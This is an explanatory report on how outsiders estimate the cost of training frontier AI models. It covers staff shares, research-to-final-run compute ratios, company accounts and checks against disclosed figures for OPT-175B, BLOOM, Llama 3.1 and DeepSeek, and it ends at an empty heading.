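Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the number of contributors by the share of working time each spent on the model, the length of the project in years and annual pay. They counted researchers, engineers and their managers but not operations staff or data centre employees.

The number of contributors comes from the developers' own lists, which name 284 people for GPT-4. The time each person spent on the model is a guess. Cottier and colleagues used a range of 5% to 80% of full-time work, with a median of 20%. At the median, 284 contributors amount to about 57 full-time employees.

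The pay estimate combines data from two salary websites, one of which supplied figures for Google software engineers. It uses base salaries of $140,000 to $160,000, plus 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits. Equity, meaning shares in the company, adds between $35,000 and $490,000. The median package is $330,000 a year, about 40% of it equity.

At that rate, 57 full-time employees cost $19 million a year. Uncertainty about working time alone means the figure could be anywhere from $5 million to $75 million, and that range doesn't account for uncertainty about pay or the length of the project.

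Staff made up 29% to 49% of total development cost across the four models. If computing for GPT-4 cost $88 million, its total cost at those shares would be $124 million to $173 million, including $36 million to $85 million for staff. The lower part of the range fits GPT-4 better. At $19 million a year, $36 million pays for about two years of work, while $85 million pays for four and a half, which is longer than the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

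Leaving out equity lowers the staff share to between 19% and 33%. An analyst estimating how much cash a developer needs would leave equity out, because granting shares takes no cash from the company. Estimating what the labour was worth means including equity, which requires valuing shares in a private company. Cottier and colleagues warn that their pay figures may be especially unreliable for OpenAI's early years.

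Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%. Its final run cost $30 million, and multiplying that by 2.2 gives $66 million for computing. Computing is the other 51% of the total, so the total is about $129 million, including $63 million for staff. By this measure Gemini Ultra cost about as much as GPT-4, although its final run cost a quarter less by the ownership method.

Cottier and colleagues think the 49% is unusually high. Google listed 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Nearly half of them are in a general category. Cottier and colleagues assume a median of about 1% of full-time work for this group, and even that may be too high.

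The staff share also depends on the uncertain price of Google's chips. If a TPU v4 cost as much as an equally fast GPU, the final run would cost $67 million and all development computing would cost $147 million. The $63 million for staff would then be only 30% of the total.

The data visualisation site Voronoi mistakenly applies the 49% to a cost for Gemini Ultra that is based on cloud rental prices and excludes staff. AltIndex made the same mistake with GPT-4.

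### Which totals fit Altman's remark

The table gives GPT-4's cost for each set of activities. The rental column applies the same multipliers to Stanford HAI's $78 million, and the last row uses the lower staff estimate of $36 million.

| Activities counted | Ownership method | Rental method |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $40 million | $78 million |
| All development computing, multiplier of 1.2 | $48 million | $94 million |
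| All development computing, multiplier of 2.2 | $88 million | $172 million |
| All development computing, multiplier of 4 | $160 million | $312 million |
| Development computing at 2.2, plus staff | $124 million | $208 million |

Both estimates for the final run are below Sam Altman's minimum of $100 million, but several of the other totals meet it. With the ownership method, the total passes $100 million if the multiplier is more than 2.5, or if the multiplier is at its median and staff cost more than $12 million. With the rental method, the total passes $100 million if spending on other computing is at least 28% of the cost of the final run.

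Because rows with and without staff both qualify, nobody can match his remark to a single one.

### The case for half a billion dollars

Yafah Edelman defines the cost of a leading model differently, as the amount a company must spend to create it, and estimates it at about $500 million. This amount covers the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, electricity and other running costs while the company designs and trains the model, a period Edelman assumes is at most a year.

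The main evidence is a leaked projection of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4:

- $416 million for computing and data
- $89 million for staff
- $39 million for other expenses

Edelman leaves out the last item and assumes that data cost very little. The remaining $506 million is 82% computing and 18% staff. The published breakdown lists electricity separately from the rest of computing, giving roughly 80% hardware, 18% staff and 2% electricity.

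Edelman also points to the capital AI companies were raising. OpenAI raised $10 billion in 2023 after $1 billion in 2019, and the startup Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion and probably spent much of it on a supercomputer. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion to train, using about as much computing as GPT-4. Over three years, Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue had grown from under $1 billion to more than $3.5 billion.

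OpenAI's 2022 expenses covered more than GPT-4. The company also ran its existing products that year and released the image generator DALL-E 2 and the speech recognition model Whisper. Edelman argues that other costs, such as offering ChatGPT free of charge, were much smaller than GPT-4's. That is plausible for ChatGPT, which appeared only at the end of November, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 accounted for nearly everything else. At rental prices, GPT-4's final run would have accounted for 19% of the $416 million, and all the computing for its development would have accounted for 41%, using the median multiplier.

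The definition is open to dispute because the hardware remains useful after the run. Edelman replies that the low rental prices in other estimates are available only to customers who sign for several years. Edelman compares such a contract to a mortgage because it covers most of the hardware's useful life, leaving the provider with little of value at the end. This is a good reason to count the whole contract when asking what a developer must commit to, but a weaker reason to charge it all to GPT-4, since OpenAI could use the chips for other models during the rest of the contract.

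The two calculations that give $500 million also measure different things. OpenAI did not own the cluster, so the leaked $416 million is largely a year's cloud computing fees for everything OpenAI did. Edelman checked the figure by estimating what it would cost to buy the cluster's hardware. The two amounts happen to be similar, which doesn't confirm either as the cost of GPT-4.

Fundraising is even weaker evidence of training cost. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it raised the $10 billion, and investors were paying for future models and products. Anthropic's $1 billion was for a model it had not yet trained. These sums reflect what the companies expected to need to compete, and $500 million is a better guide to that than $40 million.

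The leaked projection also helps check the other estimates. If OpenAI had spent the entire $416 million on GPT-4, the multiplier at rental prices would be 5.3. The true value must be lower unless much of the development happened in other years, which supports an upper end near 4. The $19 million a year for GPT-4's staff would be about a fifth of the projected payroll, which is believable for a company with several other projects.

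### The growing share outside the final run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that about $500 million of it, or roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release.

The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. According to press reports, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Without that adjustment, R&D computing would total $4 billion, and final runs would account for 12% of it. If the research cost were spread over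 three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8%.

The $3 billion that OpenAI classed as "training" was about six times the estimated cost of its final runs. Nobody outside the company knows how it separated training from research. A journalist who reported the $3 billion as the cost of the released models would be including a lot of other work.

Most of the $500 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The high ends give $1.2 billion, and even then final runs would account for only about a quarter of R&D computing.

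Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
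| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The companies' R&D totals are more reliable than OpenAI's, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. The share of MiniMax's total that went to final runs depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only outside computing services, so counting research on its own machines would probably lower its share.

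All three ratios in the last column are above 4, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues gave for a single model. Part of the difference arises because a company's R&D budget includes research for models it will release years later, or never, while the multiplier is meant to cover only work towards one model. The company ratios also compare spending, so they include the cost of chips that sit idle between experiments.

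Applying the 2024 ratio to GPT-4 gives an implausibly high figure. Multiplying $78 million by 10.4 gives about $810 million, nearly twice what OpenAI expected to spend on all computing and data in 2022.

OpenAI's total computing bills give a fairer comparison over time. At rental prices, GPT-4's final run would have cost 19% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2022. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing, including $1.8 billion to run its models for users, and the final runs of all its released models made up about 7% of the total. Both percentages depend on leaked totals and estimated run costs, but the gap between them is large, and it would be larger if the 2022 figure included the company's other final runs. An estimate limited to the final run now leaves out a larger share of a developer's spending.

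### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic also seems to have spent most of its training money on something other than final runs. According to Epoch AI, which relied on reporting by The Information, the company had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models. At an illustrative $140 million per run of 10²⁶ FLOP, $4.1 billion would pay for 29 such runs. Anthropic released far fewer new models than that in 2025, so final runs could account for most of the money only if those models took much more computing than most of its 2026 models.

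The company's spending on computing has grown too fast for one year's breakdown to apply to the next. You's figure for all of 2023 is $433 million, less than a twentieth of the bill for the third quarter of 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing information on how it divides its computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this division as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company describing computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

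About 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the computing for safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

News reports disagree about what another number, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D computing that went to AI-driven research.

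On either reading, these percentages classify computing by purpose or by who led the work. They don't separate final runs from experiments, so an outsider can't use them to calculate a multiplier for Claude. A single week of data would also be a poor basis for a multiplier, because the result would depend on whether a large final run was under way.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The evaluators could in principle report the missing split between the final run, experiments and staff, which would be better evidence than the smaller versions of GPT-3 or a leaked budget.

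### Dividing research among several models

Even with complete accounts, estimators would have to decide how to divide research costs among models, because developers use the same research in several of them. A better training method may begin as an experiment for one model, then improve its successor and every later model. No measurement can show how much of the method's cost belongs to each.

OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how much the choice matters. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $390 million, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D computing other than the final runs of released models. The table allocates that sum under three different rules. The equal-shares rule splits it among the four models that Epoch AI lists as significant in the period: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and Sora Turbo.

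| Rule for other R&D computing | GPT-4.5's share of it | GPT-4.5's total |
|---|---|---|
| Charge none of it to models | $0 | $0.4 billion |
| Divide it equally among four models | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Divide it in proportion to the cost of final runs | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion |

The three totals differ by a factor of ten, although they use the same spending and chip prices. Dividing the spending in proportion to the cost of final runs ensures that the shares add up to what the company spent, but it assumes that a model with a more expensive final run also needed more research. That is doubtful for o3, which OpenAI probably built by adding a modest amount of training to an existing model after much research into reasoning.

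Using a fixed multiplier means assuming, without saying so, that computing for experiments is proportional to computing for the final run. If every final run is multiplied by 2.2, a model with twice the final-run computing is also assigned twice the computing for experiments, regardless of how much its developer actually used.

A narrower rule would charge a model only for work that the developer would not have done otherwise, such as test runs of that model's design. This suits a company deciding whether to train one more model, since it has already paid for the earlier research. But it leaves general research out of every model's cost, so the costs of all the models add up to less than the company spent. Charging the full research budget to every model makes the total too high, because it counts the same experiments several times.

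A developer also pays nothing for the experiments behind a method that another company has published, so its own accounts understate the research that its model depends on. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computing required doubled each year.

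Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to benefit from borrowed ideas and to use a larger share of their R&D computing for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that expectation, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so borrowed ideas have not removed the need for experiments.

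## Checks against figures that developers disclosed

Outsiders can seldom compare an estimated training cost with what the developer paid. Cottier and colleagues looked for models whose developers had reported both how much computing they used and what it cost, and found two: Meta's OPT-175B and the multilingual model BLOOM. Both date from 2022 and are about the size of GPT-3. The percentages in the table show how far each estimate is from the disclosed cost.

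| Model | Cost from disclosures | Rental estimate | Ownership estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million (24% lower) | $0.7 million (65% lower) |
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $2.0 million (66% higher) | $0.8–0.9 million (25–33% lower) |

All four estimates are within a factor of three of the disclosed cost. The ownership estimate is too low for both models, while the rental estimate is too low for OPT and too high for BLOOM. However, Cottier and colleagues had to calculate both disclosed costs from partial figures.

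### OPT-175B and the hours lost to stoppages

Meta trained OPT-175B on rented A100s in Microsoft's cloud and published the engineers' logbook. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the logbook's cluster price of $2,500 an hour by 793.5 hours to get $1.98 million.

The 793.5 hours appear to be a calculated minimum. According to *OPT 175B*, a web page that collects Meta's figures, the run took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP at 147 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 1,024 chips running without a pause would need 793.5 hours, or 33 days. The run lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although one of its lead developers put it at 56 days. The cluster was therefore making progress 52% to 59% of the time.

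*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains some of the lost time. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 servers. The team estimates that at least 70 more restarts happened automatically. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and repeated the work.

A customer who reserves a cluster normally pays for it whether or not it is working. At $2,500 an hour, 56 days cost $3.4 million and 63 days cost $3.8 million. If Meta paid for the whole period, the rental estimate is 55% to 60% too low, rather than 24%, and the ownership estimate is about 80% too low.

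Other papers also use the shorter duration. *LLaMA* (2023), which describes a later Meta model, assumes that OPT took 34 days on 992 A100s, the time those chips would need at full speed. *BLOOM* (2022) lists OPT's energy use as 324 megawatt-hours, which is what 992 chips would use in 34 days at their rated 400 watts. Both figures leave out the stoppages, so their agreement does not confirm the shorter duration.

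The stoppages also weaken one piece of evidence for the development multiplier. In a footnote to their estimate of carbon emissions, Zhang and colleagues say that the total cost was roughly twice as high, but that total includes downtime as well as experiments. If downtime caused much of the doubling, experiments caused less of it than the multiplier implies.

### BLOOM and the value of a grant

BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time.

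For BLOOM's final run, Cottier and colleagues give the budget of 1.16 million A100-hours rather than the hours used. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), BigScience had 384 chips for 18 weeks, or 1,161,216 chip-hours. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the run used 1,082,990 chip-hours. The 7% difference is too small to explain the errors in the table.

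The $1.2 million figure is less certain. Cottier and colleagues started with the grant of about €3 million for the whole project and assigned 37% of it to the final run, based on that run's share of the project's energy use. The result depends on how the French state valued time on its own machine, because BigScience did not pay a market price.

BigScience itself was unsure what the computing was worth. BLOOM's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, originally listed the cost of training as $7–15 million. In *Training cost estimate*, a contributor, teven, changed this to "$2-5M in cloud computing (including preliminary experiments)", explaining that the new figure reflected equivalent cloud prices at that scale. The final run's 37% share of the new range is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. That range includes the ownership estimate and comes close to the rental estimate, so it can't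 show which method is better.

BLOOM's cost fits the ownership method better, as Cottier and colleagues note, while OPT's fits the rental method better. One explanation is that Meta rented the chips for OPT from a for-profit company, while BigScience trained BLOOM on a publicly owned machine that was not run for profit. In each case, the better method matched how the developer got its chips. This supports choosing the method case by case, although two models are too few to establish a rule.

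BLOOM also provides a rare check on the cost of electricity. Luccioni and colleagues measured the power used by the A100 section of Jean Zay during training. It averaged 200 kilowatts, of which the training itself used 109, keeping the servers switched on used 64, and cooling, networking and other infrastructure used 27. If the section had 384 chips, that is 0.52 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives about 0.75 kilowatts for an A100 in a data centre of this kind, or 44% more. But electricity averages only 9% of their estimates, so using the measured figure would lower a typical total by about 3%.

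### Two ways to count a chip's work

Published utilization figures can also mislead. To save memory, developers of large models often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed, and only some speed figures include this repeated arithmetic. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, BigScience's planners assumed that a chip would do 150 trillion operations a second in total, of which about 100 trillion would be useful.

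Cottier and colleagues list BLOOM's utilization as 48%, which corresponds to the 150 trillion operations per second per chip. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, so by the usual rule its training compute was 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Averaged over the chip-hours used, that is 99 trillion operations per second per chip, almost exactly what the planners had assumed. The useful utilization was therefore about 32%.

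The estimators calculated BLOOM's cost from its chip-hours, so their estimate did not depend on an assumed utilization rate. Someone who knew only the model's size and the amount of training data, and assumed 48% utilization, would have calculated 0.72 million chip-hours, a third fewer than the actual number.

OPT's figures probably have the same problem. The usual rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the 300 billion tokens in its training schedule, about a quarter less than Meta's total. Repeated arithmetic would explain nearly all of the difference.

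*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, puts the model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, only 7% less, so the compute is easy to estimate. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, but the developers call this an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. They think a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, so lost time could add almost half to the cost.

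*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller model whose training took about 250,000 A100-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Those figures imply a utilization of 20%, well below the usual 30% to 50%. An estimator who assumed 40% would have estimated half the actual chip-hours.

The developers of EngGPT2 also disclose a cost of €500,000, but they calculated it by assuming an average price of €2 per chip-hour. A developer's cost figure can therefore be an estimate like those outsiders make, with a more accurate count of chip-hours but an assumed price that may not be what the developer paid.

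OPT and BLOOM each took about a fiftieth of the compute reported for GPT-4. Both were trained on A100s, and their developers published enough information to calculate the chip-hours. They are therefore mainly tests of the price per chip-hour, and they make a tenfold error in the price of an A100 unlikely. They don't test how well outsiders guess chip-hours that a developer keeps secret, or what a TPU costs Google. Two cases, with one rental estimate too high and the other too low, are also too few to establish how large the error usually is.

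### Llama 3.1-405B: known hours, disputed price

Meta provided a much larger test in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1-405B. Meta reported in the model card, a summary published with the model, that training took 30.84 million H100-hours. It has also published the training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the leaked figure for GPT-4.

An outsider without the model card could have estimated the chip-hours fairly closely. Dividing the training compute by 41% of the H100's peak speed, the utilization Meta reported for the main part of the run, gives 26 million chip-hours, 16% below the published figure. Multiplying 16,000 chips by 90 days gives 34.6 million, 12% above it. The published hours imply an overall utilization of 35%. Restarts, slower phases of the run or training after the main run could explain why this is lower than 41%.

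This check was easy because Meta disclosed the compute, the utilization and the number of chips. Outsiders have none of these figures for Gemini Ultra.

The price of a chip-hour is much harder to determine. The table multiplies the published chip-hours by the H100 prices already discussed, and also includes two estimates based on the cost of owning the chips. These two use Cottier and colleagues' method, with training starting in February 2024 and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

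| Price basis | Per H100-hour | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, $24,000 per chip with its share of the server | $0.83 | $26 million |
| Ownership, $35,000 per chip with its share of the server | $1.17 | $36 million |
| Round rental price | $2.00 | $62 million |
| One-year contracts, second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $82–102 million |
| Amazon, three-year contract | $5.40 | $166 million |
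| Stanford HAI's 2025 estimate | $5.51 (implied) | $170 million |
| Amazon, one-year contract | $7.20 | $222 million |

The highest cost is more than eight times the lowest. Every row uses the same number of chip-hours, so the whole spread comes from the price per chip-hour. Because the developer disclosed the number of chip-hours, a sceptic can't blame the spread on an unreliable leak, as they could for GPT-4.

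The 2025 AI Index put the cost at $170 million, which is within 3% of what Amazon's three-year price would give. The Index does not state the price it used, but under its rules it prefers three-year cloud prices, so it probably used Amazon's or a similar one. An adjustment for inflation could explain the difference.

Meta trained the model on its own clusters, so the ownership method gives a better estimate of what it spent. Stanford HAI's estimate of $170 million is 4.7 times the ownership estimate at listed hardware prices, compared with about two times for GPT-4. Large cloud providers' published H100 prices were unusually high, well above what smaller providers charged on one-year contracts. The $170 million is an estimate of what Amazon might have charged on its standard terms, and a poor estimate of Meta's expenses.

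Even published training hours can be misleading unless it is clear which models they cover. The model card for Llama 3.1 gives a total of 39.3 million H100-hours for all three sizes. A cost estimate for "Llama 3.1" based on that total would be 27% higher than one for the largest model alone.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually complete calculation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips:

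- 2.664 million for pretraining
- 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts
- 5,000 for later training

DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. It said this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits staff costs and hardware purchases.

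The published details support the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported, though some commentators found it hard to believe. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours requires 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit formats, the same as Meta achieved with Llama. DeepSeek did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers, so the claim doesn't require exceptional efficiency. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it uses a small share of its parameters for each token.

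This check would not reveal a false parameter count or token count. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but the only source for the number of tokens is the company's own statement.

The $2 price is also reasonable. One-year H100 contracts cost more than that in late 2023 and slightly less by October 2025, and V3 was trained between those dates.

Comparisons between DeepSeek and American models were misleading when they used different prices per chip-hour. The 2025 AI Index gives training costs of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which makes Llama look about 30 times as expensive. Llama used 11 times as many chip-hours. The rest of the gap is due to price, because DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour while the Llama estimate implies $5.51. At $2 for both, the costs are $5.6 million and $62 million.

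### What SemiAnalysis and Amodei disputed

In January 2025, when DeepSeek's low figure was alarming investors in American technology companies, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They were confident that the company had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and estimated the full cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

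The $1.6 billion is nearly 290 times DeepSeek's figure, yet both could be right. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed fleet, for less than two months. The other chips were available for experiments, other models and customers, as were V3's chips whenever they weren't training V3. Patel and colleagues accepted that $6 million might be the cost of the chip time for pretraining, but they objected to treating it as DeepSeek's total spending on the model.

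Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact number. He also wrote that a fleet of 50,000 chips would have cost around $1 billion, so DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

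| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Chip time for V3's official training, at an assumed $2 an hour |
| A few tens of millions of dollars | Amodei | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without a list of what that includes |
| More than $500 million | SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek's investment in GPUs |
| About $1 billion | Amodei | The price of 50,000 chips |
| About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis | Servers for the whole fleet |

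It is fairer to compare V3's $6 million with the cost of training another single model than with the billions that commentators cited, which were company budgets. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much to train as V3.

Amodei thought ordinary progress could explain a gap of that size. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. By that estimate, a comparable model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much, or roughly $5 million to $17 million. DeepSeek's figure is near the bottom of that range, and Amodei considered V3 the weaker model. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, so he had an interest in making V3 look unremarkable, but he took DeepSeek's $6 million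 figure as given.

The size of DeepSeek's fleet is uncertain. SemiAnalysis and Amodei both used a figure of about 50,000 chips, but neither could prove it, and Amodei described it as a report that might not be true. If the fleet were half that size, the servers would have cost roughly half as much, but V3's chip-hours would be the same.

Amodei's remark is the closest thing to a disclosed training cost for any Claude model. Like Altman on GPT-4, he did not say which costs he was counting, but his remark gives both an upper and a lower limit.

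### The later figure for DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning, mainly through reinforcement learning. It did not publish a cost for this stage until September, when *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Nature. The cost given in the supplementary material is $294,000, again based on an assumed price of $2 per H800-hour.

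| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Some news reports gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1, which is misleading because R1 starts from V3. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to $5.87 million. This total still excludes the experiments that DeepSeek acknowledged running on a smaller model to prepare for R1, which used A100s that are not in the table.

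The two calculations also differ in scope. V3's total excludes research, but more than two-thirds of R1's total is for R1-Zero, which was partly a research project. There is a good case for including R1-Zero, because its output helped to produce training examples for R1. Under a strict definition that counts only the final run, R1's total would be $82,000.

R1 also gives a rare measurement of how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's cost. The stages in the table together took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, so an outsider who priced only the pretraining would have missed very little. But R1 is only one early reasoning model, and the ratio will be different for developers who do much more reinforcement learning.

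### Anthropic's accounts as a ceiling

Company accounts provide another check. A developer can't spend more on computing to train one model than it spends on all its computing over the same period, so that total is an upper limit for any estimate that covers only computing.

Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that US law requires, with the securities regulator on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

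The computing for any model that Anthropic trained entirely within 2023 must have cost less than that year's ceiling of $433 million, because the same money also paid for experiments and for answering customers' questions. An estimate of $500 million for such a model would be wrong unless it included staff costs or the purchase price of hardware that Anthropic was renting.

In April 2024, as Cottier and colleagues recount, Amodei said that leading developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. He also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are compatible because the first was a forecast for the industry and the second concerned a mid-sized model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill grew about fourfold a year, which implies about $1.7 billion for 2024, a rough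 ceiling on what the company could have spent on training that year. A $1 billion run would have taken more than half of that amount, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken 1% to 3%.

By 2026 the ceiling was too high to be of much use. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). With the third quarter, the nine-month total is about $19 billion, so a training run could have cost $100 million or $5 billion and still fallen below the ceiling.

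Training runs also don't line up with fiscal quarters. If Anthropic began training a model in May and finished in August, the upper limit on its cost is the combined total for the second and third quarters, nearly $16 billion, because nobody outside the company knows how the work was divided between them.

Much of this money was not spent on training. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and earning it required running models for customers. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025 gives a lower ceiling, but that figure comes from the press and still covers every model and experiment that year.

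The price of computing also distorts comparisons between quarters. The amended filing, as quoted by Rijo, attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. The company says that short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. If it costs 50% more, then $10 billion, half of it spent on short-term computing, buys only what $8.3 billion would buy at multi-year prices. A rising bill therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic used proportionately more chip-hours, let alone that each model took more of them to train.

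The amended filing also discloses a much larger figure, about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These payments are spread over many years, so the total doesn't set an upper limit on the cost of today's models. An estimator who divided it among the current Claude models would be including the cost of computers that later models will use.

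## What uncertainty ranges the figures should carry

Cottier and colleagues gave no range with their estimates of $40 million for GPT-4and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. An appendix to their paper gives a 90% interval for each type of estimate, rather than for each model. The estimators think the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside the interval.

### How the published intervals were simulated

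Cottier and colleagues first set an error range for each input. They judged GPU prices accurate to within a factor of two, TPU costs to within a factor of four, and chip-hours to within a factor of three. They let the ratio of a server's price to the price of its GPUs range from 1.3 to 2.1, although the three ratios they calculated for Nvidia products were all between 1.54 and 1.69.

The researchers then drew a random value for each input, calculated the cost, and repeated this many times. They divided the results by their median, so that the middle result became 1, and took the range that contained the middle 90%.

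They gave most inputs a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be below half the estimate as above double it. This suits prices and chip-hours, which can't be negative. They gave utilization and the depreciation rate a normal distribution, in which an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction.

| Type of estimate | 90% interval as a multiple of the estimate | Applied to a published figure |
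|---|---|---|
| Ownership, GPUs | 0.3 to 4 | GPT-4, $40 million: $12–160 million |
| Ownership, TPUs | 0.2 to 5 | Gemini Ultra, $30 million: $6–150 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster, GPUs | 0.5 to 2 | GPT-4, $800 million: $400 million–1.6 billion |
| Purchase price of the cluster, TPUs | 0.2 to 4 | – |

The purchase price of a GPU cluster has the narrowest interval because it depends on fewer uncertain inputs. An estimator needs the number of chips and their price, but not how long the training run lasted or how fast the chips depreciate.

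Every model of a given type has the same interval. OPT-175B, whose developers published a logbook, has the same interval of 0.3 to 4 as GPT-4, whose chip-hours come from a leak. That interval is probably too wide for OPT-175B and may be too narrow for models that outsiders know less about than they do about GPT-4.

### What an interval covers

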